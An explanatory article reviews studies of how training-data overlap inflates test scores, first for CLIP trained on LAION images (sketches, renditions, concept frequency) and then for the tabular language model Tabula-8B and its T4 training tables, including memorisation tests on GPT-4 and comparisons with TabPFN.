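Image models take much less computing to retrain than large language models. A small version of CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, trains in several days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Two research teams with overlapping members retrained it many times on different selections of images to find out why CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings so well. The first team credited the size and variety of the training data, but the second found that much of the ability came from millions of sketches and paintings in that data.

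### CLIP, LAION and the sketch tests

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one that turns images into embeddings and one that does the same for captions. Each training step takes thousands of web images with their captions and adjusts both networks so that each image's embedding is similar to that of its own caption and unlike those of the other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a heron" and "a photo of a stork", and picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. This counts as zero-shot classification, even though CLIP may have trained on many captioned pictures of herons.

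OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million image–caption pairs but did not release them. LAION-400M is an open collection of about the same size, made up of images from Common Crawl web pages and the descriptive text attached to them. A version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M does about as well as OpenAI's, so outsiders can study a comparable model and inspect its training images. Both retraining studies used LAION-200M, which leaves out duplicates and very similar images. Training on this collection instead of the full LAION-400M lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on both photographs and sketches.

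The tests in question are offshoots of ImageNet, a collection of labelled web images in 1,000 classes, nearly all of them photographs. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 drawings of the same 1,000 kinds of object, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 of them. Their creators wanted to know whether a model trained on ImageNet's photographs would recognise the same objects in another style. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, list these results:

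| Model | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | 77.2% | 27.6% | 39.8% |
| CLIP, trained on OpenAI's data | 63.4% | 42.3% | 69.2% |
| CLIP, trained on LAION-400M | 62.9% | 49.4% | 73.5% |

CLIP is worse than the older model on photographs but far better on drawings. Sketches lie outside ImageNet, but nobody had designed the tests to lie outside a general web crawl. The result is therefore weaker evidence than many researchers thought that CLIP generalises to styles outside its training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near copies of 3.1% of the test sketches in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. For 98% of the sketches, the most similar image in LAION-400M was closer than anything in ImageNet.

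### Deleting the images closest to the test

To measure closeness, the 2023 team embedded all the images with a CLIP model and computed s(t, x), the cosine similarity between a test image t and a training image x. The nearest-neighbour similarity of test image tᵢ to a training collection D is

sᵢ(D) = the largest value of s(tᵢ, x) for any image x in D.

CLIP classified sketches more accurately when their nearest neighbour in LAION was more similar. Its accuracy was 35% when the similarity was only 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a near copy. This comparison has the same weakness as a clean subset, because drawings with many lookalikes online probably show familiar objects in familiar poses.

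The team therefore retrained models after removing images from LAION-200M. In the first round they removed 50, 100 or 150 million images, choosing those closest to a test's images, those farthest from them, or a random selection. Removing the closest images hurt accuracy much more than removing random ones, while removing the farthest 100 million had little effect. To check whether the closest images were simply better training data for any purpose, the team tested some of the models on handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, which look nothing like ImageNet. On these tests the pattern was often reversed, and models trained without the closest images did better.

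Deletions on this scale also remove many images that aren't especially similar to the test images, so the main experiment was more selective. The team called the full set of values sᵢ(D), one for each test image, the "similarity gap", and trimmed LAION until its similarity gap matched ImageNet's. For example, if the ImageNet image closest to a sketch of a heron had a similarity of 0.6 to it, they deleted every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. They did the same for every other sketch, each with its own threshold. They also added ImageNet's images to the LAION data, with captions such as "a photo of a heron". The nearest training image to each sketch was then exactly as close as the nearest one in ImageNet.

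They did this for ImageNet-Sketch, for ImageNet-R and for four tests made of photographs, and then for all six together:

| Training images | Images deleted | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | none | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| Without those closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| Without those closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
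| Without those closest to any of the six tests | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

Accuracy on the sketches fell by 5.4 points after the team deleted over 160 training images for every test sketch. Most of the deleted images can't have been copies, so the drop is probably larger than leakage alone would cause. The team didn't replace the deleted images, but this shrank the training set by only 4%, and accuracy on photographs barely changed.

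The team then compared CLIP with models trained only on ImageNet. Among those models, accuracy on photographs predicts accuracy on sketches quite well, and a model that scores 68.34% on photographs should score roughly 14% on sketches. CLIP scored 44.78% on sketches, about 30 points higher than predicted, even though its closest training images were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's. Researchers call this gap between actual and predicted accuracy "effective robustness". The 2023 paper concludes that CLIP "leverages its dataset scale and diversity to learn more generalizable features".

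The team saw a gap in this argument. They had deleted sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but sketches of other animals and objects were still in the training data. They wrote that they couldn't remove the whole domain because they saw no clear way to define it. For example, it is unclear whether a classifier should count a tattoo as a sketch, or a small drawing printed on a mug in a photograph.

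### Deleting every clear sketch and painting

A year later, the same five researchers and two new colleagues built the texture-based classifiers described earlier, which they had previously thought impractical. Mayilvahanan and colleagues set them to 98% precision, which left recall low, at only 35% for renditions on the validation images. One classifier detected photographs and the other detected renditions, and the team treated an image as ambiguous if the two disagreed. From LAION-200M they obtained 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions, and left out the remaining 64% of the images.

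The photograph classifier's precision was 95%, a little below the target, on a separate sample of 3,000 images. The photographs-only set therefore probably still contained some renditions, which would make CLIP look better at transfer than it is.

The team first ran the classifiers on the 2023 training set from which they had deleted the images closest to all six tests. At least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, compared with 7.9% before the deletions. The number of clearly recognisable renditions fell from about 16 million to about 12 million, so three quarters of them remained.

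The team also cleaned the test sets, because some images were not in the intended style. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. DomainNet has pictures of 345 kinds of object in six styles, and about a tenth of the sampled "paintings" were photographs. The team kept only the test images that the classifiers confidently placed in the intended style, which cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847.

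They then trained CLIP on four collections of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of which contain photographs and seven of which contain renditions.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
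| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions, but it was slightly more accurate on photographs than when trained on the random sample. On the original, uncleaned rendition tests, accuracy fell less, from 40.66% to 21.98%, presumably in part because those tests included stray photographs, which were easy for the photographs-only model.

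The random sample contained an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions, but it also had many ambiguous images, such as collages and pictures of text, which the photographs-only set lacked. These ambiguous images probably explain little of the difference, because the training sets in the last two rows of the table combined only confidently labelled photographs and renditions, and accuracy on renditions still returned to about 40%.

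### Why both results can be right

The 2023 team removed close neighbours of the test items from the training images, while the 2024 team removed the whole domain. A study of forecasting models makes the same distinction. After the 2023 deletions, CLIP could no longer train on lookalikes of a particular sketched heron, but it could still learn from millions of other drawings how outlines and shading represent solid objects. Removing the lookalikes lowered CLIP's score on sketches by about 5 points, and removing all clear renditions lowered its average score across the seven tests by about 22 points. Both results can be accurate because the teams measured the effects of removing different sets of images.

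The 2023 comparison with the expected 14% no longer supports the conclusion drawn from it. The classifiers label 0.4% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images as renditions at the strict setting and 1.2% at the default one, so a model trained on ImageNet has seen roughly 5,000 to 15,000 renditions. The pruned CLIP had seen at least 12 million. The researchers had matched the two training sets on how similar the nearest image was to each test sketch, but not on how many fairly similar images there were. According to their appendix, LAION still had 8.9 million images within 10% of the similarity limit for a test sketch after pruning, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet.

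When CLIP was trained only on photographs, its effective robustness on sketches and renditions fell close to that of ImageNet-trained models. The 30-point advantage that the team had credited to scale and diversity therefore seems to have come largely from one kind of diversity, the inclusion of training images in the same style as the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that the new result challenges their earlier paper.

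Domain familiarity probably had a larger effect than leakage. Subtracting one loss from the other would give 5 points for leakage and 17 for domain familiarity, but these figures aren't valid because the studies used different tests and different amounts of training data.

### Objections about boundaries and scale

The 2024 researchers put doubtful cases, such as tattoos and printed mugs, in an ambiguous class and left them out. This seems reasonable, since they needed two sets of clear examples and didn't have to classify every image correctly. One person assigned most of the labels, but when two others relabelled 3,000 images, the majority verdict agreed with the original label 93% of the time. However, the result applies to clear photographs and clear renditions, and doesn't estimate how much CLIP learns from a photograph of someone holding a drawing.

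The team did not match the objects in the two sets. If people on the web mostly draw some things, such as dragons, a photographs-only collection has fewer examples of those things as well as fewer drawings. The high accuracy on photographs suggests that the mismatch did little harm to CLIP's knowledge of everyday objects, but the team left a controlled comparison for later work.

Scale is harder to settle. The largest photographs-only collection had 57 million images, about a seventh of what OpenAI used. To see whether size made a difference, the researchers repeated the comparison with 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images and computed

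relative accuracy = accuracy with photographs only ÷ accuracy with a random sample of the same size.

For most rendition tests, this ratio was around 0.4 at every size. Since it stayed flat over a fourteenfold increase, there is no reason to expect that several hundred million photographs would close the gap. This is still an extrapolation from a single small network design. The researchers cite earlier work in which models with different designs and training methods had similar effective robustness when trained on the same data.

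### What carries over from one style to another

Even when trained only on photographs, CLIP classified 17.81% of renditions correctly. Each test has at least 200 classes, so guessing would score at most 0.5%. Some of the 17 points above chance may come from renditions that the classifier missed in the training images, but probably not many. The rest is transfer from photographs to another medium.

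In a further experiment that supports the same conclusion, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with photograph collections of different sizes and added renditions step by step. The more photographs a model was trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The models evidently learned something about object shapes from photographs that they could apply once they had also trained on some renditions. Even so, a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of extra photographs. The team also looked for the best mixture for both kinds of test, but the paper reports it inconsistently. The main text recommends one to three photographs per rendition, while a figure caption gives the reverse ratio.

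"Renditions" is a broad category, and a model might learn to read sketches by training on paintings. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with much smaller training sets, of roughly 0.5 to 10 million images. They started with captioned photographs and added pictures from DomainNet, choosing which styles and which objects to include and keeping the total size comparable. They then tested every model on sketches of the same held-out objects:

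| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the held-out objects |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet objects | 19.2% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet objects | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches including the held-out objects | 44.3% |

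Training on clip art, paintings and other non-photographic styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, although the model had seen no DomainNet sketches. A researcher who defines the domain as "sketches" would therefore report much more transfer than one who defines it as "renditions".

The second and fourth rows show that training on some sketches was slightly worse than training on none. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using a shortcut. If all the training sketches show one group of objects, the model can learn that a sketch always shows one of those objects. Those objects were still possible answers in the test, so the model would tend to choose them and get the held-out objects wrong. To check this, the researchers used training sketches of objects that were not possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. Partial exposure to a domain can therefore lower accuracy,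 an effect that auditors would miss if they only counted matching images.

The 36.9% is an example of compositional generalisation, in which a model handles a new combination of things that appeared separately in its training data. Here, the objects appeared in photographs and the style in sketches of other objects. The model still scored 7.4 points below the one trained on sketches of the tested objects. Kempf and colleagues think compositional generalisation may explain the small drop in the 2023 study, where sketches of nearly everything remained after the pruning, but they add that other causes would have to be ruled out first.

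This ability failed for one style, DomainNet's "quickdraw" pictures, which are bare line doodles. The model classified 50.7% of them correctly when its training data included doodles of the same object, but 1.7% when the only doodles in the data were of other objects. The researchers first suspected captions that named the style, but replacing them with neutral ones didn't help. They then compared which internal units the network relied on for the same object in different styles, and found less overlap for doodles than for the other styles. Apparently the network had learned to process doodles largely separately from other styles, so what it had learned about dogs from photographs didn't help it recognize a doodled dog.

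### How often CLIP saw each object

Training data can resemble a test in subject matter as well as style. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, mostly objects, appeared in five training collections. An image counted towards a concept only if its caption contained the word and a separate image-tagging model detected the concept in the picture. The researchers then compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

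Performance followed the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of training images with the concept).

Each tenfold increase in the number of images added about the same number of points. The table gives average accuracy for one model trained on CC-3M, a collection of 3 million images, and one trained on LAION-400M.

| Matching training images | Trained on CC-3M | Trained on LAION-400M |
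|---|---|---|
| None found | 5.1% | 47.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 13.9% | 46.4% |
| 10 to 100 | 20.2% | 50.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 32.9% | 56.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 44.3% | 65.0% |

Close copies of test images can't explain this trend. When the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to ImageNet's test photographs from LAION-200M, accuracy was considerably lower but still rose with the logarithm of the count. Models trained entirely on synthetic images showed the same trend.

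Udandarao and colleagues conclude that the reported performance of such models "does not constitute 'zero-shot' generalization", because the training data contained the concepts. This is fair if zero-shot means that a concept was absent from the training data. CLIP's users use the term more loosely, to mean that nobody trained the model on the test's own examples, and the objection is weaker against that meaning.

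Finding no matches in a collection of 400 million images is weak evidence that a model never saw something. In the first row of the table, the LAION-trained model got 47.4% right on concepts with no matches found in the training images, slightly more than on those with one to ten. It may have generalized to some of these concepts from related images. More likely, many were in the data and the search missed them. The researchers had set the tagger to avoid false matches even if it missed real ones, and they excluded these concepts from their main plots for that reason.

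The trend is also a correlation. Rare concepts may be harder for reasons besides rarity, since many of them are bird species and aircraft models that look alike. The researchers made a test of 290 rare concepts, called "Let It Wag!", and found that 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Some of that gap presumably comes from the similarity between classes. The gap seemed to narrow for larger models, so the results for small CLIP models may not apply unchanged to much bigger ones.

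The frequency of objects in CLIP's training data also predicts how well it handles new combinations of them. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses items from two standard tests of matching images to captions. The objects in each item had all occurred in the training data, but never all together. CLIP found images from captions about as well for these items as for familiar combinations, but was slightly worse at finding captions from images. Its success rose with the geometric mean of the objects' counts. If one object occurs in 10,000 training images and another in 100, the mean is √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000, so a rare object lowers CLIP's expected success on the whole combination.

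These results support real transfer, but the researchers counted objects by the same strict method. Captions often leave out background objects, so some "new" combinations had probably appeared in the training images. The study covers only combinations of objects, and the doodle results suggest that an object and a drawing style may not combine as easily.

### Finding or making images that CLIP has not seen

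Developers often fine-tune CLIP on pictures in a few styles and then test it on another to measure generalisation. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, checked whether exposure in pre-training predicts the results. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. The similarity between the image's embedding and that of its correct label, measured before fine-tuning, was a much better predictor. Accuracy was close to zero for images where this similarity was low and nearly perfect where it was high.

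The researchers used this score to divide five collections of test images into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" parts, and found that every fine-tuning method they tried did badly on the second part. These names are misleading about exposure, because the researchers based the division on how well CLIP had learned an image's label and did not search the training data. An "out-of-pretraining" picture could have been in LAION with a useless caption. The finding does suggest that fine-tuning adds little to what CLIP already knew, and that some test scores that developers credit to a fine-tuning method come from pre-training.

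Images unfamiliar to CLIP are hard to find, so *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tries to make CLIP forget familiar ones. It trains the model to treat DomainNet images like random noise, which significantly lowers its zero-shot accuracy. This takes far less compute than retraining. But a model that has unlearned a domain may differ a good deal from one that never learned it, and the procedure may damage other abilities, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how familiar the domain was to CLIP.

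Another option is to make pictures so strange that the web is unlikely to contain them. For years researchers tested robustness by adding blur, noise or compression artefacts to ImageNet photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found LAION images with the same flaws, since people often upload blurry and badly compressed pictures, so in *LAION-C* they designed six artificial distortions. One rebuilds the picture using other pictures as small tiles, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

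Two findings suggest, but don't prove, that LAION contained nothing similar to the new test images. Models did much worse on the new test than on the old one, and the new images were farther from LAION's on a standard statistical measure, at about 70 compared with 40 for the old ones. The lower performance is weak evidence, because a distortion can make a test hard simply by hiding the object. The distance is better evidence, though an average distance doesn't exclude a few similar images.

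The best models nevertheless equalled or outperformed the best of 19 human volunteers on the distorted pictures. If the distortions were new to the models, this is considerable transfer, and more than the sketch experiments would suggest. The underlying photographs were less new, because Li and colleagues took them from ImageNet's validation set and tested many models fine-tuned on ImageNet's training set. The 2023 retraining team had found near copies of 2.7% of the validation images in that training set.

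## Tabula-8B and the tables in its training corpus

Copies of a table are harder to find than copies of a sentence or a picture, because a table is still the same dataset after someone sorts the rows, rearranges the columns and shortens the column names. Copies of forecasting datasets are also hard to find, because they circulate under new names and in different units. An exact-text search can miss all such copies.

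Tabula-8B is a language model for tables, and its developers released the model, its training tables and its tests. Two outside researchers later searched the training tables for the tests on which the model had done best, and found several. It is less clear how much of the model's score depended on these matches.

### How a language model predicts a column

The usual task with a table is to predict one column, called the target, from the others. A bank might use income, age and past debts to predict whether a customer will repay a loan. Standard programs such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, train from scratch on each table. They don't use the meaning of the column names, so what they learn from one table doesn't help with the next.

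Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024), in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, instead turned each row into text. For a table of weather records, the prompt contains a question about the value of "weather", the possible answers (sun, rain and snow), and a description of the day in phrases such as "The precipitation is 1.0". The model is correct only if it writes exactly "rain". Users can put a few completed rows, called shots, before the row in question. In the quartile tasks, where the target is a number such as a price, the developers divide its values into four ranges that each hold a quarter of the rows, and the model picks a range.

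Tabula-8B is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, fine-tuned on a collection of tables called T4. The developers started with 627 million tables from Common Crawl and the code-sharing site GitHub. They filtered out tables that were too small, not in English, or full of code or personal data, which left about 4 million tables with 2.1 billion rows. For each table, a program chose a target column at random from those that looked suitable. The training loss counted only the model's predictions for that column, and the model could see earlier rows of the same table so that it would learn to use shots (example rows with their answers).

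The developers tested Tabula-8B on 329 public datasets from five benchmarks. With no labelled rows to learn from, it was 17 percentage points more accurate than random guessing. With 1 to 32 labelled rows, it was 5 to 15 points more accurate than XGBoost and an early version of TabPFN, a neural network trained on artificial tables, given the same number of rows. On a table of breast tumours, Tabula-8B classified 94% of the test rows correctly with no labelled rows, while XGBoost classified 57% correctly after training on four. The underlying Llama 3 model may have learned enough about tumours from its training text to classify them, or one of the two training stages may have included this old and popular table.

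### The developers' own audit

Gardner and colleagues looked for the test datasets in T4 by comparing column names. They flagged the 102 of 329 datasets whose column names all appeared in a single training table. When they also required the same number of columns, 62 remained. They concluded that "at most one-third" of the benchmark tables might occur in training, and expected many false matches from generic names such as "Date", "Open" and "Close". But the true share could be higher than one-third, because the check misses any copy with renamed columns.

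Tabula-8B was less accurate on the flagged datasets than on the others. XGBoost, which had not trained on T4, was also less accurate on them, so they were probably harder. Tabula-8B's lead over XGBoost was also larger on the unflagged datasets. Comparing these leads gives better evidence than an ordinary clean-subset comparison, because XGBoost's scores give some idea of how hard each group is. However, the flagged datasets tend to have uninformative column names, which take away a language model's main advantage over XGBoost and could hide a gain from exposure.

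The developers gave several reasons to expect little leakage. Tabula-8B was trained on only about 8 billion of T4's 100 billion tokens, so it may never have been trained on a table that T4 contains only once or twice. They had removed exact duplicates and shuffled the rows, which makes memorisation less likely. They also suspected that fine-tuning leads to less memorisation than pre-training, and cited earlier studies in which contamination had mixed effects or no effect.

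The first reason seems the strongest. If the model saw a random 8% of the tables, it had an 8% chance of training on a particular table and about a 28% chance (1 − 0.92⁴) of training on at least one of four copies. A match in T4 is therefore only weak evidence that Tabula-8B saw the data.

### Searching T4 for the best results

In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) retested Tabula-8B on 165 datasets from UniPredict, the largest of the five benchmarks, with four shots per question. Searching all of T4 was too much work, so they concentrated on the ten datasets with the highest accuracy. They searched for distinctive identifiers, such as the names of Pokémon, and for unusual combinations of values that would reveal a copied row even if the column names had changed. They also searched for facts that would solve a task even if none of its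 rows were in T4.

T4 contains one of the test datasets in full. The dataset describes 753 American women, and Tabula-8B was 99.6% accurate at predicting whether each was in the labour force. Row 728 describes a 41-year-old woman with three children aged 6 to 18 and a family income, excluding her own earnings, of 77 (in thousands of dollars). Row 728 of the T4 copy has the same values and includes the answer, "no", but some column names differ slightly ("k618" instead of "kids618", and "inc" instead of "nwifeinc"). The other 752 rows also match, including their answers. The developers' column-name check would have missed this copy.

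Tabula-8B was trained on less than a tenth of T4, so it may not have been trained on this table. Even if it was, it may have been trained to predict a different column. Gorla and Puduppully's conclusion that the model was trained on every test row with its answer is therefore too strong. The prompt also includes each woman's hours of paid work and her wage, which are both zero for row 728, so a model can probably infer the answer without having memorized the row.

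The stock and cryptocurrency datasets have the same problem. In one, the model must pick the range that contains Bitcoin's closing price on 27 May 2019. That day's record, including the closing price of 8,805.78, appears in three parts of T4. But the prompt already gives an "adjusted" closing price, also 8,805.78, so the model can pick the range that contains that number. The researchers found similar matches for datasets on Netflix, Tesla and Yahoo, and noted that the tasks would be easy even without leakage.

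In the third form of leakage, tables unrelated to the test dataset contain the facts needed to answer it. In a dataset from the exercise company Peloton, the task is to predict the weekday of a workout given its date. The researchers found none of the dataset's records in T4, so it would pass a normal audit. They then found 844 T4 records containing both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday". Most came from power-grid monitoring, and others from bus timetables and reports of transit delays. Tabula-8B, which scored 99.4% on the Peloton dataset, could have memorised which dates go with which weekdays instead of learning to work them out.

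Gorla and Puduppully call this "task leakage", but it is closer to ordinary factual knowledge than to copied test items. It is a problem only if the score is meant to measure reasoning about tables, because looking up a weekday doesn't require any. A related model that had never trained on T4 scored 94.2%, so most of the ability could have come from Llama 3's original training rather than from T4. Testing on dates a century from now, which few tables mention, would help distinguish memory from calendar arithmetic.

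The researchers found some form of leakage in eight of the top ten datasets. They did not search T4 for low-scoring datasets, so nobody knows whether it contains those just as often. A table of diabetes patients would have made a good comparison. It appears to be in the benchmark ten times under different names, which suggests that it is very common on the web. Yet Tabula-8B scored only 68% to 71% on the ten versions, compared with 65% for always answering "no diabetes". If T4 contains this table, its presence did not help much.

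*Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports that an earlier search of T4 for matching column names and cell values found no samples from the CARTE benchmark.

### Always giving the commonest answer

Gorla and Puduppully compared Tabula-8B with a majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common answer in the test set, because an audit cannot show whether a score is impressive. On a dataset about strokes, both were 94.9% accurate, because few of the patients had had a stroke. Tabula-8B did no better than the baseline on 65 of the 165 datasets (39.4%).

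The median gain over the baseline depended heavily on the type of task. It was 2.5 points on tasks with two possible answers, −0.3 points on tasks with several categories, and over 32 points on quartile tasks. Quartile tasks have a low baseline by design, because each answer is correct for about a quarter of the rows.

The baseline is stricter than it may seem. It uses the answers to the whole test set to find the commonest one, while Tabula-8B sees four completed rows. A model can also learn something useful and still lose to it. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa:

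κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) ÷ (1 − accuracy expected by chance),

where "by chance" means giving each answer as often as the model does, but to random rows. On a dataset of Uber trips, Tabula-8B was 8.7 points below the baseline, yet κ was 0.17, so its answers did carry some information. Only 12 of the 165 datasets had a κ below zero. The 39.4% therefore doesn't mean that the model learned nothing about those tables. Nor does it refute the reported lead over XGBoost, which had equally few rows to learn from.

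### A sister model tuned without tables

Tabula-8B might owe its gains to T4's tables, or merely to practice at following a prompt. To find out, Gorla and Puduppully fine-tuned the same Llama 3 model on Alpaca, a set of 50,000 general instructions and answers, such as tips for staying healthy. They compared the resulting model, also called Alpaca, with Tabula-8B on the 119 datasets without quartile tasks:

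| Model | Average accuracy | Difference from the majority-class baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, not fine-tuned | 47.7% | −9.4 points |
| Majority-class baseline | about 57.0% | 0 |
| Alpaca | 58.6% | +1.6 points |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | +6.5 points |

Alpaca reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy (58.6 ÷ 63.5). This is less damaging to Tabula-8B than it sounds, because always giving the most common answer would reach about 90% of its accuracy. Alpaca achieved 10.9 points of Tabula-8B's 15.8-point improvement over Llama 3, or 69%, and 1.6 points of its 6.5-point gain over the majority-class baseline, or about 25%. The 69% is the best estimate of how much of Tabula-8B's improvement came from instruction practice, though much of that may be learning to answer in the required form.

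Leakage explains little of the remaining difference between the two models. When the researchers excluded five datasets they considered contaminated, Tabula-8B's average lead over Alpaca fell only from 4.9 to 4.1 points. They may have missed other leaked datasets, but the evidence so far suggests that training on T4 modestly improved Tabula-8B's performance on tables that had not leaked.

Alpaca's instructions contained no tables, but Meta had already trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion undisclosed tokens, which surely included tables. The comparison therefore shows what fine-tuning on T4 adds to Llama 3, but not how either model would do if it had never been trained on tables.

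### What the quartile tasks add

On quartile tasks, Alpaca beat the baseline by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 34.0 for Tabula-8B. Alpaca's instructions had not included answers such as "between 25.3 and 50.1", so the researchers trained another version, Alpaca+Q, with 10,000 extra examples in this format. They took these from 20 of the benchmark's quartile datasets and tested the model on the other 26. Alpaca+Q beat the baseline by 25.8 points, which closed 71.3% of the gap between Alpaca and Tabula-8B.

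| Quartile datasets | Tabula-8B's gain over the baseline | Alpaca+Q's gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 12 on stocks and finance | 66.1 points | 48.2 points |
| 14 on other subjects | 6.5 points | 6.7 points |
| All 26 | 34.0 points | 25.8 points |

Gorla and Puduppully attribute 71.3% of the gap to familiarity with the format and the rest to contaminated datasets. Neither explanation is certain. The extra examples came from real tables, including Roblox stock prices, so Alpaca+Q could also learn that a closing price is usually close to the opening price. It therefore had both task exposure and domain exposure.

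The control may also have some leakage. Four of its 20 training datasets were about insurance costs, and so was one of the test datasets. On that test dataset, Alpaca+Q scored 83.4% and Tabula-8B scored 65.9%. Without it, the 71.3% would fall to about 67%.

Tabula-8B's lead on financial data could come from leakage, if the model memorised prices. It could also come from domain familiarity, if training on the many price tables in T4 made the model better at copying the adjusted price from the prompt and finding the right range. Testing both models on prices from after the collection of T4 would help distinguish these explanations.

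The equal scores on the 14 other datasets are stronger evidence against Tabula-8B. On these, 10,000 rows from 20 tables helped as much as billions of tokens from T4. But with only 14 datasets, the average could easily shift by a few points.

Someone could settle more of this by removing the known copies from T4, retraining Tabula-8B, and checking whether it still gets 99.6% on the labour-force table. This wouldn't be very expensive, since Gardner and colleagues trained the model in about six days on one machine with eight GPUs.

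Gorla and Puduppully studied one model and half of its tests. They chose Tabula-8B because its developers had released enough for others to check. They suspect that their findings apply to other language models for tables, because none of the five influential papers they reviewed reported a majority-class baseline or checked for contamination. Those omissions make the published scores hard to interpret, but they don't show that the scores are inflated.

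### Tables that language models know by heart

When the training data are secret, outsiders can test whether a model can recite a table. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the opening rows of a data file and asked for the next ones. In other tests, they asked the models to continue from rows at random places in the file, fill in one distinctive missing value, or give only the first token of the next row. Some values in a table are essentially random, so a model that consistently reproduces them must have seen them.

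GPT-4 could reproduce all of Iris and Wine, two small tables that students often use to learn statistics. Both models could also reproduce rows from the middle of the Titanic passenger list. They could reproduce only the first rows of Adult, a larger table of census data, perhaps because online tutorials often show the first rows of a table.

To see whether memorisation affected accuracy, the researchers changed a few digits that hardly mattered for the prediction and disguised names and ID numbers. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting who survived the Titanic fell from 96% to 82%, close to the 79% of logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Its accuracy on Adult stayed at 81%. Across the five memorised tables, such changes and other reformatting lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points. On five newer or less accessible tables, they made no clear difference.

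This is good evidence of leakage, because the prediction problem stayed almost the same while the memorised text became harder to recognise. The 6 points measure the leakage only roughly, since a model may still recognise a disguised table. GPT-4 also did reasonably well on the new tables, mostly by using world knowledge. When the researchers replaced the column names with X1, X2 and so on and rescaled the numbers, accuracy fell sharply on most tables, old and new.

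A model may have seen a table even if it can't recite it. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, instead used multiple-choice questions that asked a model to pick a row's missing values or spot the real row among four altered ones. They found signs of contamination in four of eight popular tables, including cases where recital tests had found nothing. But they counted a model as contaminated if it did significantly better than random guessing, and a model can sometimes do that by knowing which values are common or which plausibly occur together. They treat beating baselines built from the table's own statistics as stronger evidence.

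### Models trained on artificial tables

A model trained only on artificial tables can't have memorised a real test table. TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. A program creates rules that link the columns, generates rows from these rules, and hides part of the target column for the network to predict. Once trained, the network takes the completed rows of a real table along with rows whose target values are missing, and predicts those values without further training.

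This is still true of recent versions, with an exception. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model released in May 2026 and "pretrained exclusively on synthetic data". But *Real-TabPFN* (2025) presents a variant of the second version that was trained further on real tables, which improved its results on 29 small datasets. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), those tables came from OpenML and Kaggle, which also supply many benchmarks. Whether TabPFN can be assumed free of exposure therefore depends on the variant.

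TabPFN-3 beats all other models on the standard benchmark TabArena, including conventional programs that engineers have tuned for each table. If the domain is real tables, its whole advantage over those programs is transfer. The developers could still have adjusted the generator that produced its training tables until the model did well on public benchmarks, which would fit the model to the tests even if no test table entered the training data. The result also isn't evidence in favor of Tabula-8B, whose main strength was using the meaning of column names when it had few or no completed rows.

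A model that has not seen the test datasets can serve as a baseline for measuring whether exposure helped another model. *FlexTab* (2026), which presents a model trained on real tables, uses TabPFN v2.6 as this baseline. FlexTab's median score was 0.2% lower than TabPFN's on datasets with no match in FlexTab's training data and 0.3% lower on those with a match, so exposure had no visible benefit.

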